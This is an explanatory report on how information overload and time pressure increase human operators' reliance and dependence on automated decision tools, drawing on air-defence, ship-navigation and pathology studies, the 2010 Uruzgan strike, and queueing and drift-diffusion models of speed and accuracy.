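# How information overload and time pressure increase dependence on automated decision tools

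## What dependence on an automated decision tool means and how it is measured

An automated decision tool is software that filters information, assesses a situation or recommends an action to a person, called the operator, who then decides. Such tools estimate how much of a tissue sample is tumour, advise ships' navigators on avoiding collisions and help air-defence crews tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones. Many operators have too much data and too little time, which gives them a reason to rely on the software. Three separate questions each need their own kind of evidence: whether operators do rely on it more under these conditions, whether they are mistaken to do so, and whether they could still work without it.

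The Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. At a computer control station, the operator sees tracks, the moving objects that the radar has detected. Each track has a location, a speed, perhaps some electronic emissions, and a reply or no reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes several modes, which differ in how much they leave to the operator. In manual mode, the operator weighs these cues and labels the track as friend, unknown or hostile. In automatic identification mode, the software assigns the label. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the software also ranks the threats, and the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic engagement mode, the system fires unless someone halts it.

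The running example is a simplified version of the semi-automatic operator. A stream of tracks appears on her screen, the software recommends engaging or holding fire for each one, and she confirms or refuses the recommendation.

### Information overload, time pressure and workload

Information overload has no single accepted definition, according to *Dealing with information overload* (Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti, 2023), a review of 87 studies and papers. Most definitions describe an inverted U, in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. The usual explanation for the decline is that information arrives faster than the operator can process it, and information overload here means that state. Time pressure means a deadline shorter than the time the operator would need to decide with her usual care. Workload is the total demand of all the tasks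 she must do at once, and it varies with her capacity to meet that demand as well as with the tasks themselves (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*).

Information overload, time pressure and high workload often occur together, but each can occur alone. An intelligence analyst with no deadline has information overload if her inbox grows each day by more than she can read. If she reads at a steady pace and lets the rest pile up, she has neither time pressure nor a high workload. An air-defence operator who sees one clear track on a quiet night and has ten seconds to respond is under time pressure alone. An operator who watches a calm screen while keeping the log, following two radio channels and supervising a trainee may have a high workload, even though she can absorb all the data and no single decision is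 urgent.

Information overload and time pressure are hard to separate in research because the standard definitions and instruments blend them. *Information Overload in Emergency Medicine Physicians* quotes a definition from the 1990s under which overload occurs when the demands on a person's time for processing information exceed the time available, which is nearly the same as time pressure. The NASA-TLX, a widely used workload questionnaire, has a similar problem. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* lists its six dimensions as mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. Temporal demand is time pressure, so a tighter deadline can raise the workload score even if nothing else changes.

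### The four functions a tool can take over

"Using a tool" covers very different arrangements. The standard framework goes back to *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which argued that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Work in this tradition distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the air-defence cell, the radar and its filters gather information, the software analyses it to label a track as hostile, the recommendation to engage is the choice of action, and the launch carries it out.

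A tool can perform each function to a greater or lesser extent. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of automation in judging, describes these levels for information gathering. At the low level, the computer collects and displays information and offers filters. At higher levels, it highlights what is relevant, then filters and prioritises what the human sees. At the highest level, it does all of this without displaying any information.

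Filtering can make an operator more reliant on software than recommendations do, because it can remove tracks before she sees them. When the software recommends an engagement, the track is still on the screen, and she can disagree. Kahn and colleagues explain that AEGIS, the US Navy's counterpart to the Patriot, has a setting that automatically drops tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. An operator cannot disagree with the software about an aircraft she never sees, so her reliance on the filter is close to total. A record of which recommendations she accepted would not show that reliance.

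Tools that recommend and tools that act leave the human different work. Griffiths and colleagues built two versions of a tool for a simulated air traffic control task. One highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant still had to project the paths and judge whether the two would come too close. The other changed one aircraft's altitude itself and logged the change, so a participant could go a long time without projecting any paths.

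A decision cycle repeats the same four functions of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. By then the situation has changed, and observing starts again. The best-known version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, a US Air Force officer. In the "orient" step, a person uses what they already know to make sense of what they have observed. Our operator observes a track, orients by working out what it probably is, decides whether to engage and acts by confirming or refusing. A tool may shorten any of these steps, but people do not necessarily use the time saved at one step to take greater care at the next.

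### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

Reliance means following the tool's output in a particular decision. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong and the operator could have known better, for instance from the identification friend or foe (IFF) reply on her own screen. Dependence is a lasting condition in which a person or organisation can no longer do the task adequately without the tool.

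Operators depend on a decision tool if they would struggle to do the job without it, regardless of how often they accept its recommendations. Suppose an air-defence operator accepts 98 of 100 recommendations after comparing each with the track's speed, course and identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. She relies heavily on the tool but could continue working if it failed. Her colleague overrules the recommendations several times an hour, but he has only ever worked with the tool's filter on and would struggle to pick out tracks from the clutter without it. He is therefore more dependent on the tool, although he relies less on its recommendations.

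Published studies use these terms more loosely. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a pair of experiments on ship navigation, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) use "dependence" for what this report calls reliance. Many researchers also ask participants how much they trust the tool, but trust is an attitude and a poor guide to behavior. A meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, cited by Pharmer and colleagues, found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they followed it. One reason is that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

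Automation bias is the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Because it concerns how an operator reaches a decision, she can show it even when every recommendation is correct. It causes harm when the tool fails, through two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that in some of them a human confirmed an engagement against a track the system had misidentified. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in 2016. The driver was watching a film when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had ignored several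 alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, but none warned him of the trailer.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the number of decisions that match the tool's output divided by all decisions. It can be computed from an ordinary log, but high agreement alone cannot prove over-reliance. It may mean that the tool is good, or that the operator would have reached the same answers unaided. For example, if the tool is right on 90 of 100 tracks, one operator might accept the 90 correct recommendations and reject the ten wrong ones, while another accepts all ten wrong recommendations and only 80 of the correct ones. Both have an agreement fraction of 0.9, but the first has made no mistakes and the second has made twenty.

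Agreeing with an aid too rarely can do more harm than agreeing too often. In an earlier ship-navigation experiment that Pharmer and colleagues describe, participants followed an aid only 71% of the time, although it was 87% reliable. The ships passed more than twice as far apart when participants followed the aid.

The correctness of final decisions is a limited measure of dependence, because when a tool is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was correct on 75% of trials, under four ways of presenting its advice. "Appropriate reliance", the share of trials on which they followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% under the plainest presentation to 66.9% under the richest. The conditions differed in how often participants followed the AI, but not in how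 well they told good advice from bad. A participant who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

Many researchers therefore ask for a decision before the advice as well as after it. This gives the switch fraction, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define as the number of decisions that the user changed to agree with the system, divided by the number on which the two at first disagreed. If the operator and the tool disagree at first about 20 tracks and she changes her mind on 15, the fraction is 0.75. Agreement that would have happened anyway drops out. Whether she was right to switch is still unknown, and to find out one has to compare both decisions with the truth. For a two-way choice such as engage or hold fire, an initial disagreement can end in four ways:

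| First decision | Tool | Final decision | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Researchers measure acceptance of wrong advice in different ways. Suppose an operator judges 100 tracks with a tool that is wrong on ten of them. Her first decision is right on eight of those ten, but she switches to the tool's wrong answer on four. On the other two, she makes the same mistake as the tool and keeps her decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the user initially disagreed with the tool and calculates the share of wrong recommendations to which she switched, which is four out of eight, or 50%. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts every wrong recommendation that matches the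 final decision, including the two where the tool changed nothing, which gives six out of ten, or 60%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 28 pathology experts, divides the correct judgements overturned by wrong advice by all the assisted judgements, which gives four out of 100, or 4%. The experiment's own figure of about 7% was calculated this way, so a reader who takes it as the chance of accepting a wrong recommendation will badly underestimate that chance.

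None of the three counts is enough to establish that the operator could have known better. That requires a record of what evidence she had and whether she had time to look at it. Over-reliance on a good tool is also hard to observe because the tool rarely errs, so experimenters use tools that err often. The two AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust*, for example, were right 71% and 64% of the time. It is unclear how far people's behaviour with such tools carries over to one that fails once in a thousand cases.

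### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The method comes from research on advice between people, in which, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts, a "judge" hears an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. The formula is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

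Suppose the operator first estimates a 40% chance that a track is hostile, then sees the tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the tool's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the tool, and 1 that she adopted its estimate. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, while a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI found a mean weight of about 0.54. A rational person would move roughly halfway towards well-meant advice that is independent of their own estimate.

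The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, although the person and the tool may agree for good reason. When the two are close, small movements produce large values. For example, a first estimate of 58, advice of 60 and a final answer of 62 give a weight of 2. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers often force values outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. They instead used a normalised version, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the final answer and the advice. This version always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish movement towards the advice from movement away from it. An operator who starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and ends at 30 has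 a weight of −0.5 on the original formula but 0.25 on the normalised one, as if she had moved a little towards the advice.

An average weight can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may describe a crew whose members all move halfway toward the tool's advice, or one in which half ignore the tool and half copy it. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. Moving from 40 to 50 was too small a change if the track was hostile, and a change in the wrong direction if it was an airliner.

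Weight of advice and the switch fraction can be measured only if the person gives a first answer before the advice appears. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Our operator, however, sees the recommendation at the same time as the track, and requiring her to record her own judgement first would take seconds she may not have. It might also make her think harder than she otherwise would, in which case the laboratory figures would understate reliance in the field.

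### Measuring dependence

All of these measures concern what people do while the tool is working. Testing whether they depend on it requires taking it away or letting it fail. Griffiths and colleagues let the tool fail in their air traffic control simulation with 204 students. The software missed six of 30 conflicts between aircraft, and the experimenters recorded how many of the six the participants resolved by hand and how quickly, which they call return-to-manual performance. Participants whose tool normally resolved conflicts by itself were slower to step in than those whose tool only highlighted possible conflicts.

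This is closer to dependence than any agreement score, but it captures only the short-term part. The students had learned to do the task by hand that same day, so a slow response probably reflects wandering attention and is little evidence of how skill fades over years of disuse. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance rarely measure loss of skill. Laboratory studies capture an organisation's dependence even less well. A battery's operators may each be able to identify tracks by hand, but the battery may still be unable to do without the software because it no longer has enough of them on shift to cover the sky.

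## How information overload leads people to let a tool select for them

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. When information is plentiful, attention becomes scarce, and people have to choose what to focus on. Simon concluded that computers ease the load on people only if they take in more information than they put out. By that standard, a new sensor that adds 50 tracks to an air-defence operator's screen increases her load, while software that reduces 200 tracks to the 10 worth examining eases it.

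Filtering software becomes attractive when an operator receives more information than she can read. A backlog forms, and a filter is often the most practical way to cope with it.

### How a backlog forms

Take an operator who reads incoming reports and needs six minutes for each on average, which gives her a capacity of ten an hour. Nine an hour looks manageable, but reports arrive irregularly. Three may come at once and then none for half an hour, and she can't use the quiet half hour to read reports that nobody has sent yet. For random arrivals, queueing theory gives the mean time between a report's arrival and the moment she finishes it:

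mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

| Reports arriving per hour | Share of her time spent reading | Mean time in the system | Mean number of reports on her desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 |
| 10 or more | All of it | No stable value | Keeps growing |

Going from 9 to 9.5 reports an hour doubles the delay, although she still has nothing to read for 5% of her shift. A small rise in the number of reports may therefore suddenly overload a desk that kept up last month.

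The formula assumes that a single operator takes reports in order of arrival, never drops one, and works at the same average speed however long the queue is. It also assumes that reports arrive independently, that reading times follow an exponential distribution and so vary widely around the six-minute mean, and that the arrival rate has been steady long enough for the queue to settle. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real work. Reports tend to come in bursts when something happens, which makes delays longer. More uniform reading times make delays shorter, and no queue would form if reports came exactly six minutes apart and each took exactly six minutes to read. The formula also assumes that every report can wait, but in air defence the aircraft keeps moving, so a long enough delay means the operator misses the track altogether.

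### Ways of coping

In a 1960 paper, the psychologist James G. Miller listed seven responses to overload. A tool can take over most of them, at least in part.

| Response | What the overloaded operator does | What a tool can do in her place |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves some items unprocessed | Nothing directly, though it can cause omissions of its own |
| Error | Processes items wrongly | Nothing directly, though it can add errors of its own |
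| Queueing | Puts items off until a quieter period | Store the backlog and sort it by urgency |
| Filtering | Skips certain types of item, by some order of priority | Remove or rank items before she sees them |
| Approximation | Responds in broader, less precise categories | Replace the details with a label or a summary |
| Multiple channels | Shares the work among several people | Process several streams at once |
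| Escape | Leaves the task or cuts off the input | Carry on in an automatic mode |

People filter information with or without software, and filtering it by their own idea of what is happening works poorly when that idea is mistaken. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, hundreds of alarms and warnings reached the control room in a very short time. According to *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, the operators coped by concentrating on a few wrong explanations and ignoring some of the evidence against them.

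Military units have described similar trouble. *The Battle of Cognition against the Tyranny of Information Overload* (Bates, 2010), a student paper at the US Naval War College, quotes an account from the 1st Marine Division in which intelligence sections received masses of data with little bearing on their mission. According to the account, almost every technique for managing the flow failed. The paper also quotes two Army writers complaining that too many units overwhelm their leaders with inessential detail. These are first-hand recollections, not measurements.

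A software filter is tempting when reports arrive faster than an operator can read them. Suppose that 20 reports arrive each hour and she can read ten. Her backlog grows by ten an hour, and she would have to more than double her speed to keep up. A second operator would only raise capacity to match arrivals, which is still not enough to keep the queue stable. A filter that lets through eight reports an hour cuts the mean time a report spends waiting and being read to 30 minutes, without any new staff.

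The same filter can make the organisation dependent on it. If her superiors staff the desk for eight reports an hour and the filter then fails, the backlog will again grow by ten reports an hour.

### Does more information make decisions worse?

People with a backlog cannot read everything. *Human Information Processing* (1967), by the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert, is the usual source for the further claim that extra information makes their decisions worse. They argued that as a person's surroundings become more complex, the person processes information in a more sophisticated way up to a peak, and more crudely beyond it. They expected the peak to differ between people. Later writers turned this into a general curve on which decision quality first rises and then falls as information increases.

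The popularity of the inverted-U curve is weak evidence for it, because most definitions of overload in the review by Arnold and colleagues already include the curve. If overload means the range in which more information does harm, no study could find overload harmless. Researchers can test whether a given task has such a range and where it begins. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments on the related question of whether people choose worse when they have more options, and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. Individuals also differ. When Chewning and Harrell (1990) asked people to predict a firm's financial distress from four, six or eight pieces of information, about a third showed signs of overload, leaving some of the information unused and deciding less consistently.

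Experienced commanders often perform better with more information. In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998) studied 29 Israeli Air Force commanders over 74 sessions in a training simulator. Each commander defended against an air attack by allocating aircraft, sending them to intercept intruders and diverting them when necessary. The researchers compared complete with incomplete information, and limited with unlimited time to decide. Complete information usually improved performance, but mid-level field commanders gained nothing from it when they were short of time. Top strategic commanders also tended to change their earlier decisions less often than field commanders.

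This fits the idea that people need time to turn information into better decisions, and that some need more time than others. The field commanders' decisions failed to improve, but they didn't get worse. The study also wasn't designed to overload participants, and a trained commander may be well able to absorb a complete picture of an air attack.

A later pair of experiments varied the amount of information more directly. In the first, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory moved four units around a gridded map to capture hidden targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and the participants received one, five or nine reports of its position. Each report had a 50% chance of being correct and was otherwise off by one square, so combining reports could reveal the target's exact position. If one report placed it at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8.

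The extra reports didn't help participants capture targets faster. The average time was 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and the differences were not statistically significant. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. An algorithm that combined the same reports perfectly captured targets much faster with five or nine reports than with one, so the additional information was useful, but the participants could not use it in the time they had.

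In the second experiment, 28 pairs of students shared the job, with one partner handling intelligence and the other moving the units. In half of the pairs, each partner saw only the information for their own role, and in the other half, both saw everything. Seeing everything made no significant difference to capture times, but it lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation, from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale, and their trust in their partner, from 3.76 to 3.42. The lower ratings of understanding may reflect lost confidence more than lost understanding, because performance did not significantly worsen.

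The evidence that performance actually falls is better for increases in the number of things people supervise. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. They performed significantly worse with 16 than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast tempo. But each extra missile brings more decisions as well as more data, so the result reflects overall workload, not just information overload.

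In these studies, extra information sometimes helps and sometimes makes no difference, and it worsens performance less often than the curve would suggest. The argument for a filter still holds, because it requires only that an algorithm can use more information than a person can. However, none of the studies offered participants a filter, so they explain why an operator might want one but don't show how readily she would let it select for her.

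### What the operator never sees

At 20 reports an hour, 100 reports arrive in five hours. Suppose that ten of them matter. Without a filter, the operator has time to read 50, and if she picks them at random, she will find about five of the ten. The filter passes 40 reports, including nine that matter, and she has time to read them all. Relying on it is clearly sensible, although she could probably do better than random picking by quickly scanning the headings herself, which would narrow the gap.

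The filter removed one important report, which is an omission error, and it is hard for her to notice because she sees only the 40 reports the filter kept. She often sees it make the opposite mistake of keeping unimportant reports, since 31 of those 40 turn out not to matter. She could judge all 40 perfectly and still come away trusting the filter more than it deserves.

If she has time to check, she can catch a bad recommendation more easily than a wrongly discarded report, because the track is still on her screen. To check the filter, she has to look through what it threw away. Reading six of the 60 discarded reports at random would take her 36 minutes and give her a 10% chance of finding the one that matters. During an overload, when she relies on the filter most, she does not have 36 minutes to check it.

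For the same reason, it is hard to show that an operator relied too much on a filter. She can't have known that the filter was wrong about a particular report she never saw, though she or whoever set up the system may have known that it makes this kind of mistake.

Filters also remove detail from what they pass on. Cummings and colleagues use the term "data fusion" for software that filters raw information from different sources and combines it into groups before display. They describe two versions of a tool for matching missiles to missions. The first listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, with only light filtering. The second searched for suitable matches itself and showed the results graphically. Military users agreed that the detailed version caused too much work, but felt that the graphical one left out too much for them to fully understand the problem.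 Unlike these users, an operator whose filter deletes a whole track does not know that anything is missing.

Wrong guidance about what to attend to can be worse than no guidance. In the experiment with student pairs, the reports came from two sources, one 90% accurate and the other 10%. When the display swapped the two accuracy figures, the average capture time was 17.0 seconds, compared with 13.2 when it gave no figures. Correct figures reduced the time to 11.2 seconds, but the difference from no figures was not statistically significant. The participants could still read both sources. If the software had hidden the source it labeled unreliable, they would have lost most of the accurate reports and had no chance of discovering the mistake.

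### The Uruzgan air strike

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. A US Special Forces team was searching the village of Khod, and its commander believed the vehicles carried insurgents coming to attack him. He could not see the vehicles, so he relied on the crew of a Predator drone, who were watching from an air base in Nevada, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The crew radioed what they saw to an air controller at his side. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed their assessments to the crew in a chat window.

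The strike became an example of information overload in January 2011, when the New York Times reported that Air Force and Army officials considered overload an underlying cause of the crew's failure to pass on crucial information. However, two official lists of the problems, both published in 2010, do not mention the volume of data. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010), which covers the Army's own investigation under Major General Timothy McHale, lists a drone crew that reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" evidence against an attack, and command posts that failed to analyse the situation. The US Air Force (2010) summarised the problems as ones of communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making.

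The detailed record also shows that the crew read the messages in question. According to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Geographical Imaginations' minute-by-minute reconstruction from the investigation's files, the analysts reported a child near one of the vehicles at 5:36 a.m. and two children two minutes later. The crew responded at once, with swearing and disbelief, and the pilot passed the message on as "two possible children". When the air controller later asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew settled on early teens. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, describes this as a negotiation in which analysts, crew and controller gradually reclassified the children as "adolescents".

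Soon after 7:10 the analysts sent the crew another message, saying that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far from the US troops to be outflanking them. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed the assessment to the troops on the ground. Between then and 8:46, when the helicopters struck, the vehicles stood still for at least half an hour while their passengers made repairs.

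Information overload explains little of this, because people who argue with a message have had time to read it. McHale thought the crew's desire for a strike had skewed their reports. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, their squadron commander objected that the air controller had been leaning towards a strike before they were. The two men disagreed about who first favoured a strike, but both explanations concern what people expected and wanted to see.

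Capacity was under some strain elsewhere. The analysts' commander in Florida doubled the staff in every position to follow the vehicles and dozens of people. In the operations centre at Kandahar, the officer on night duty normally monitored eight to ten operations at once. He made no log entries for about two hours and did not wake his superiors. But this was the main operation that night, and he had been in the post for three weeks with little training, so inexperience seems a better explanation than volume. The mixture of video, chat and radio may have made it easier for the drone crew to cling to their first interpretation, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, but the published findings do not establish this.

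The drone crew, rather than software, selected what the ground commander heard, which left him in much the same position as an operator who sees only what a filter lets through. His air controller could ask how old the children were because some version of that report had reached him, but he could not ask about the analysts' view that the vehicles were driving away, which had not. A better filter in Nevada would not have solved this, since the crew already had both messages on their screen.

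## How time pressure weakens judgement and crowds out checking

An operator can have all the evidence she needs on her screen and still lack the time to use it. A deadline weakens her own judgement of each track and makes testing the tool's recommendation less worth the time. Both effects push her towards accepting the recommendation, which is often sensible.

### How people adapt to a deadline

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, recorded what people look at under time pressure. Sixteen students repeatedly chose one of four gambles. Each gamble could pay from one cent to $9.99, depending on which of four outcomes came up, and at the end the students played one of their choices for real money. The screen hid every probability and payoff behind a box that opened only while the student held the mouse cursor over it, so the software could log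 what they read, in what order and for how long. The students had unlimited time on half of the problems and 15 seconds on each of the others. In a second experiment, ten students did the same task with a limit of 25 seconds.

| Average per problem | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit (second experiment) | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Total time reading boxes | 25.7 s | 8.1 s | 26.2 s | 12.8 s |
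| Time per box | 0.67 s | 0.49 s | 0.65 s | 0.56 s |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Under both time limits, the students read fewer items and read each one faster. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most important outcome, although this difference was not statistically significant under the 25-second limit.

Students given 15 seconds also showed signs of changing strategy. A person can study one gamble completely before turning to the next, or compare all four on a single outcome before turning to another outcome. The hurried students moved towards the second approach, though the shift was small and just missed statistical significance, and they divided their time more unevenly between outcomes. Payne and colleagues found no such shift with 25 seconds. They suggest that as a deadline tightens, people first speed up, then read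 selectively, and switch to a simpler strategy only when that is not enough. This order is a hypothesis, because it rests on comparing two small groups, not on observing the same person pass through all three stages.

Under a 15-second limit, the students' choices got worse at first and then recovered. Payne and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is making the best possible choice every time. The average fell from 0.62 without a limit to 0.48 with one, but nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 of the 40 problems.

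A computer simulation in the same work helps explain why a simpler strategy can keep decisions accurate when time is short. The researchers ran ten decision rules on randomly generated problems, counted elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and stopped each rule after a fixed number of them. The most thorough rule scores each option by multiplying the value of each feature by its importance and adding up the results. It needs about 28 steps for two options with two features each, and about 400 for eight options with eight features each. A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important feature, discards every option that falls below a cutoff on it, and then moves to the next feature.

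Under a severe time limit, looking roughly at every option usually works better than looking carefully at only some of them. With a limit of 50 steps, the thorough rule's score fell from 1.0 to about 0.2 in one group of problems, because anyone using it runs out of time before reading all the options. Elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule in three of the four kinds of problem, and its average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56.

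A tool's recommendation fits this adaptation well. To judge a track herself, the air-defence operator has to read several cues, including the IFF reply, but she can read the recommendation in a moment, and every track has one. If she stops weighing the cues and reads only the recommendation, she is simplifying in much the same way as the hurried students. The students had no tool, however, so the experiments make this only a reasonable guess about operators.

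### What stress adds

Deadlines often come with danger, and stress seems to affect attention even when people have plenty of time. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that people use a narrower range of cues as they become more aroused, losing the peripheral ones first. A little narrowing may help by shutting out distractions, but further narrowing starts to exclude cues that the task requires.

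In 1987 Giora Keinan tested stress separately from time pressure. He gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit, and threatened some of the students with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and looked through them less systematically. A frightened operator may therefore stop checking options early even when she has time to continue.

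Narrowed attention could make the operator rely more on the tool if the recommendation sits in the middle of the display and the IFF reply in a corner. It could also make her overlook the recommendation if she fixes on the radar picture. The effect would depend on what she treats as central, which depends on the display and her training. Studies of students who expect a shock are also weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave when expecting a missile.

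### The trade between speed and accuracy

The drift-diffusion model quantifies how much a deadline weakens judgement. Suppose the operator has to decide whether a track is hostile or friendly. She keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. Each observation moves the total up, towards "hostile", or down, towards "friendly". Most observations point the right way, but some are misleading, so the total fluctuates as it climbs or falls. She decides "hostile" if the total reaches an upper threshold, *a*, and "friendly" if it reaches a lower threshold, −*a*.

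Two other quantities describe the evidence. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves in the right direction, and the noise, *s*, measures how much it wanders. Clear evidence has a high drift relative to its noise. The standard results are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the value inside it grows. A higher threshold makes the operator slower and more accurate, because a run of misleading observations is less likely to carry the total all the way to the wrong side. With *v* and *s* both set to 1, the formulas give these results:

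| Threshold | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 0.87 | 85% | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 90% | 0.88 |
| 2.3 | 99% | 2.25 |

The time units are arbitrary. If one unit is ten seconds, the operator needs about nine seconds on average to be right 90% of the time and a little over two seconds to be right 73% of the time.

Cutting her time from 2.25 units to 0.88 lowers her accuracy by nine percentage points. Cutting it further, from 0.88 to 0.23, saves less than half as much time but lowers accuracy by another 17 points. Tightening a moderate deadline slightly may therefore turn a small loss of accuracy into a large one.

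The table is a best case. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues analysed six models of choices between two alternatives and showed that five of them reduce to drift-diffusion. They also showed that drift-diffusion is statistically optimal, meaning that no other way of using the same evidence is more accurate at a given speed. A real operator who panics or reads the wrong cue first will do worse. The formulas also leave out the time she needs to find the track on the screen and press a button. They give only an average, so some decisions would take much longer and overrun a strict deadline.

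A low threshold is sometimes the right choice. Bogacz and colleagues proved that there is always a trade-off between speed and accuracy that maximises right answers per unit of time. Suppose two time units pass between one decision and the arrival of the next track. In 100 units, an operator with a threshold of 1.1 makes about 31 right decisions and 3.5 wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, she makes about 33 right decisions and 12 wrong ones. The lower threshold is better if only right decisions count. The higher one is better once the harm from a wrong decision exceeds about a fifth of the benefit of a right one, and in air defence the harm can be far greater than that.

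People can also be too careful. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which delay reduced what participants could earn. Those instructed to emphasise accuracy had lower expected earnings than those instructed to emphasise saving effort.

### When the tool is the better judge

Suppose the operator has a tool that is right 85% of the time. Her own accuracy is 90% when she can spend 0.88 units of time on a track, 85% at about 0.61 units, and 73% at 0.23 units. With less than about 0.61 units per track, she gets more tracks right by accepting every recommendation than by judging for herself.

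*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) centres on a comparison between an aid's reliability and the reliability of doing the task by hand, and predicts that a person's use of the aid depends on the difference. A deadline widens that difference by making manual work less reliable, while the aid stays the same. But the operator can misjudge the difference in either direction, because she may know her accuracy from calm training sessions and have little idea how accurate she is when she has only two seconds.

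The operator can also combine the tool's recommendation with her own evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, prior information moves the starting point of the running total of evidence. When a tool that is right 85% of the time recommends "hostile", the total should start at about 0.87 on the hostile side instead of at zero. This is already past the hurried operator's threshold of 0.5, so the best she can do is accept the recommendation without looking at the track.

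The unhurried operator, with a threshold of 1.1, still looks at the evidence before deciding. She needs only another 0.23 of evidence to agree with the tool, but 1.97 in the other direction to overrule it. Her overall accuracy stays at 90%, and her mean time drops from 0.88 units to about 0.27. But she catches only about 38% of the tool's errors, compared with the 90% she would have caught if she had ignored the recommendation and judged every track from zero.

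With the tool, she is as accurate overall as she was without it, and more than three times as fast. An observer who tested her only on the tool's errors would see her accept more than six in ten and might well diagnose automation bias. A high rate of commission errors is therefore compatible with sensible use of a good tool. Whether using the tool is worthwhile depends on what she does with the time saved and whether the tool's errors are worse than her own would have been.

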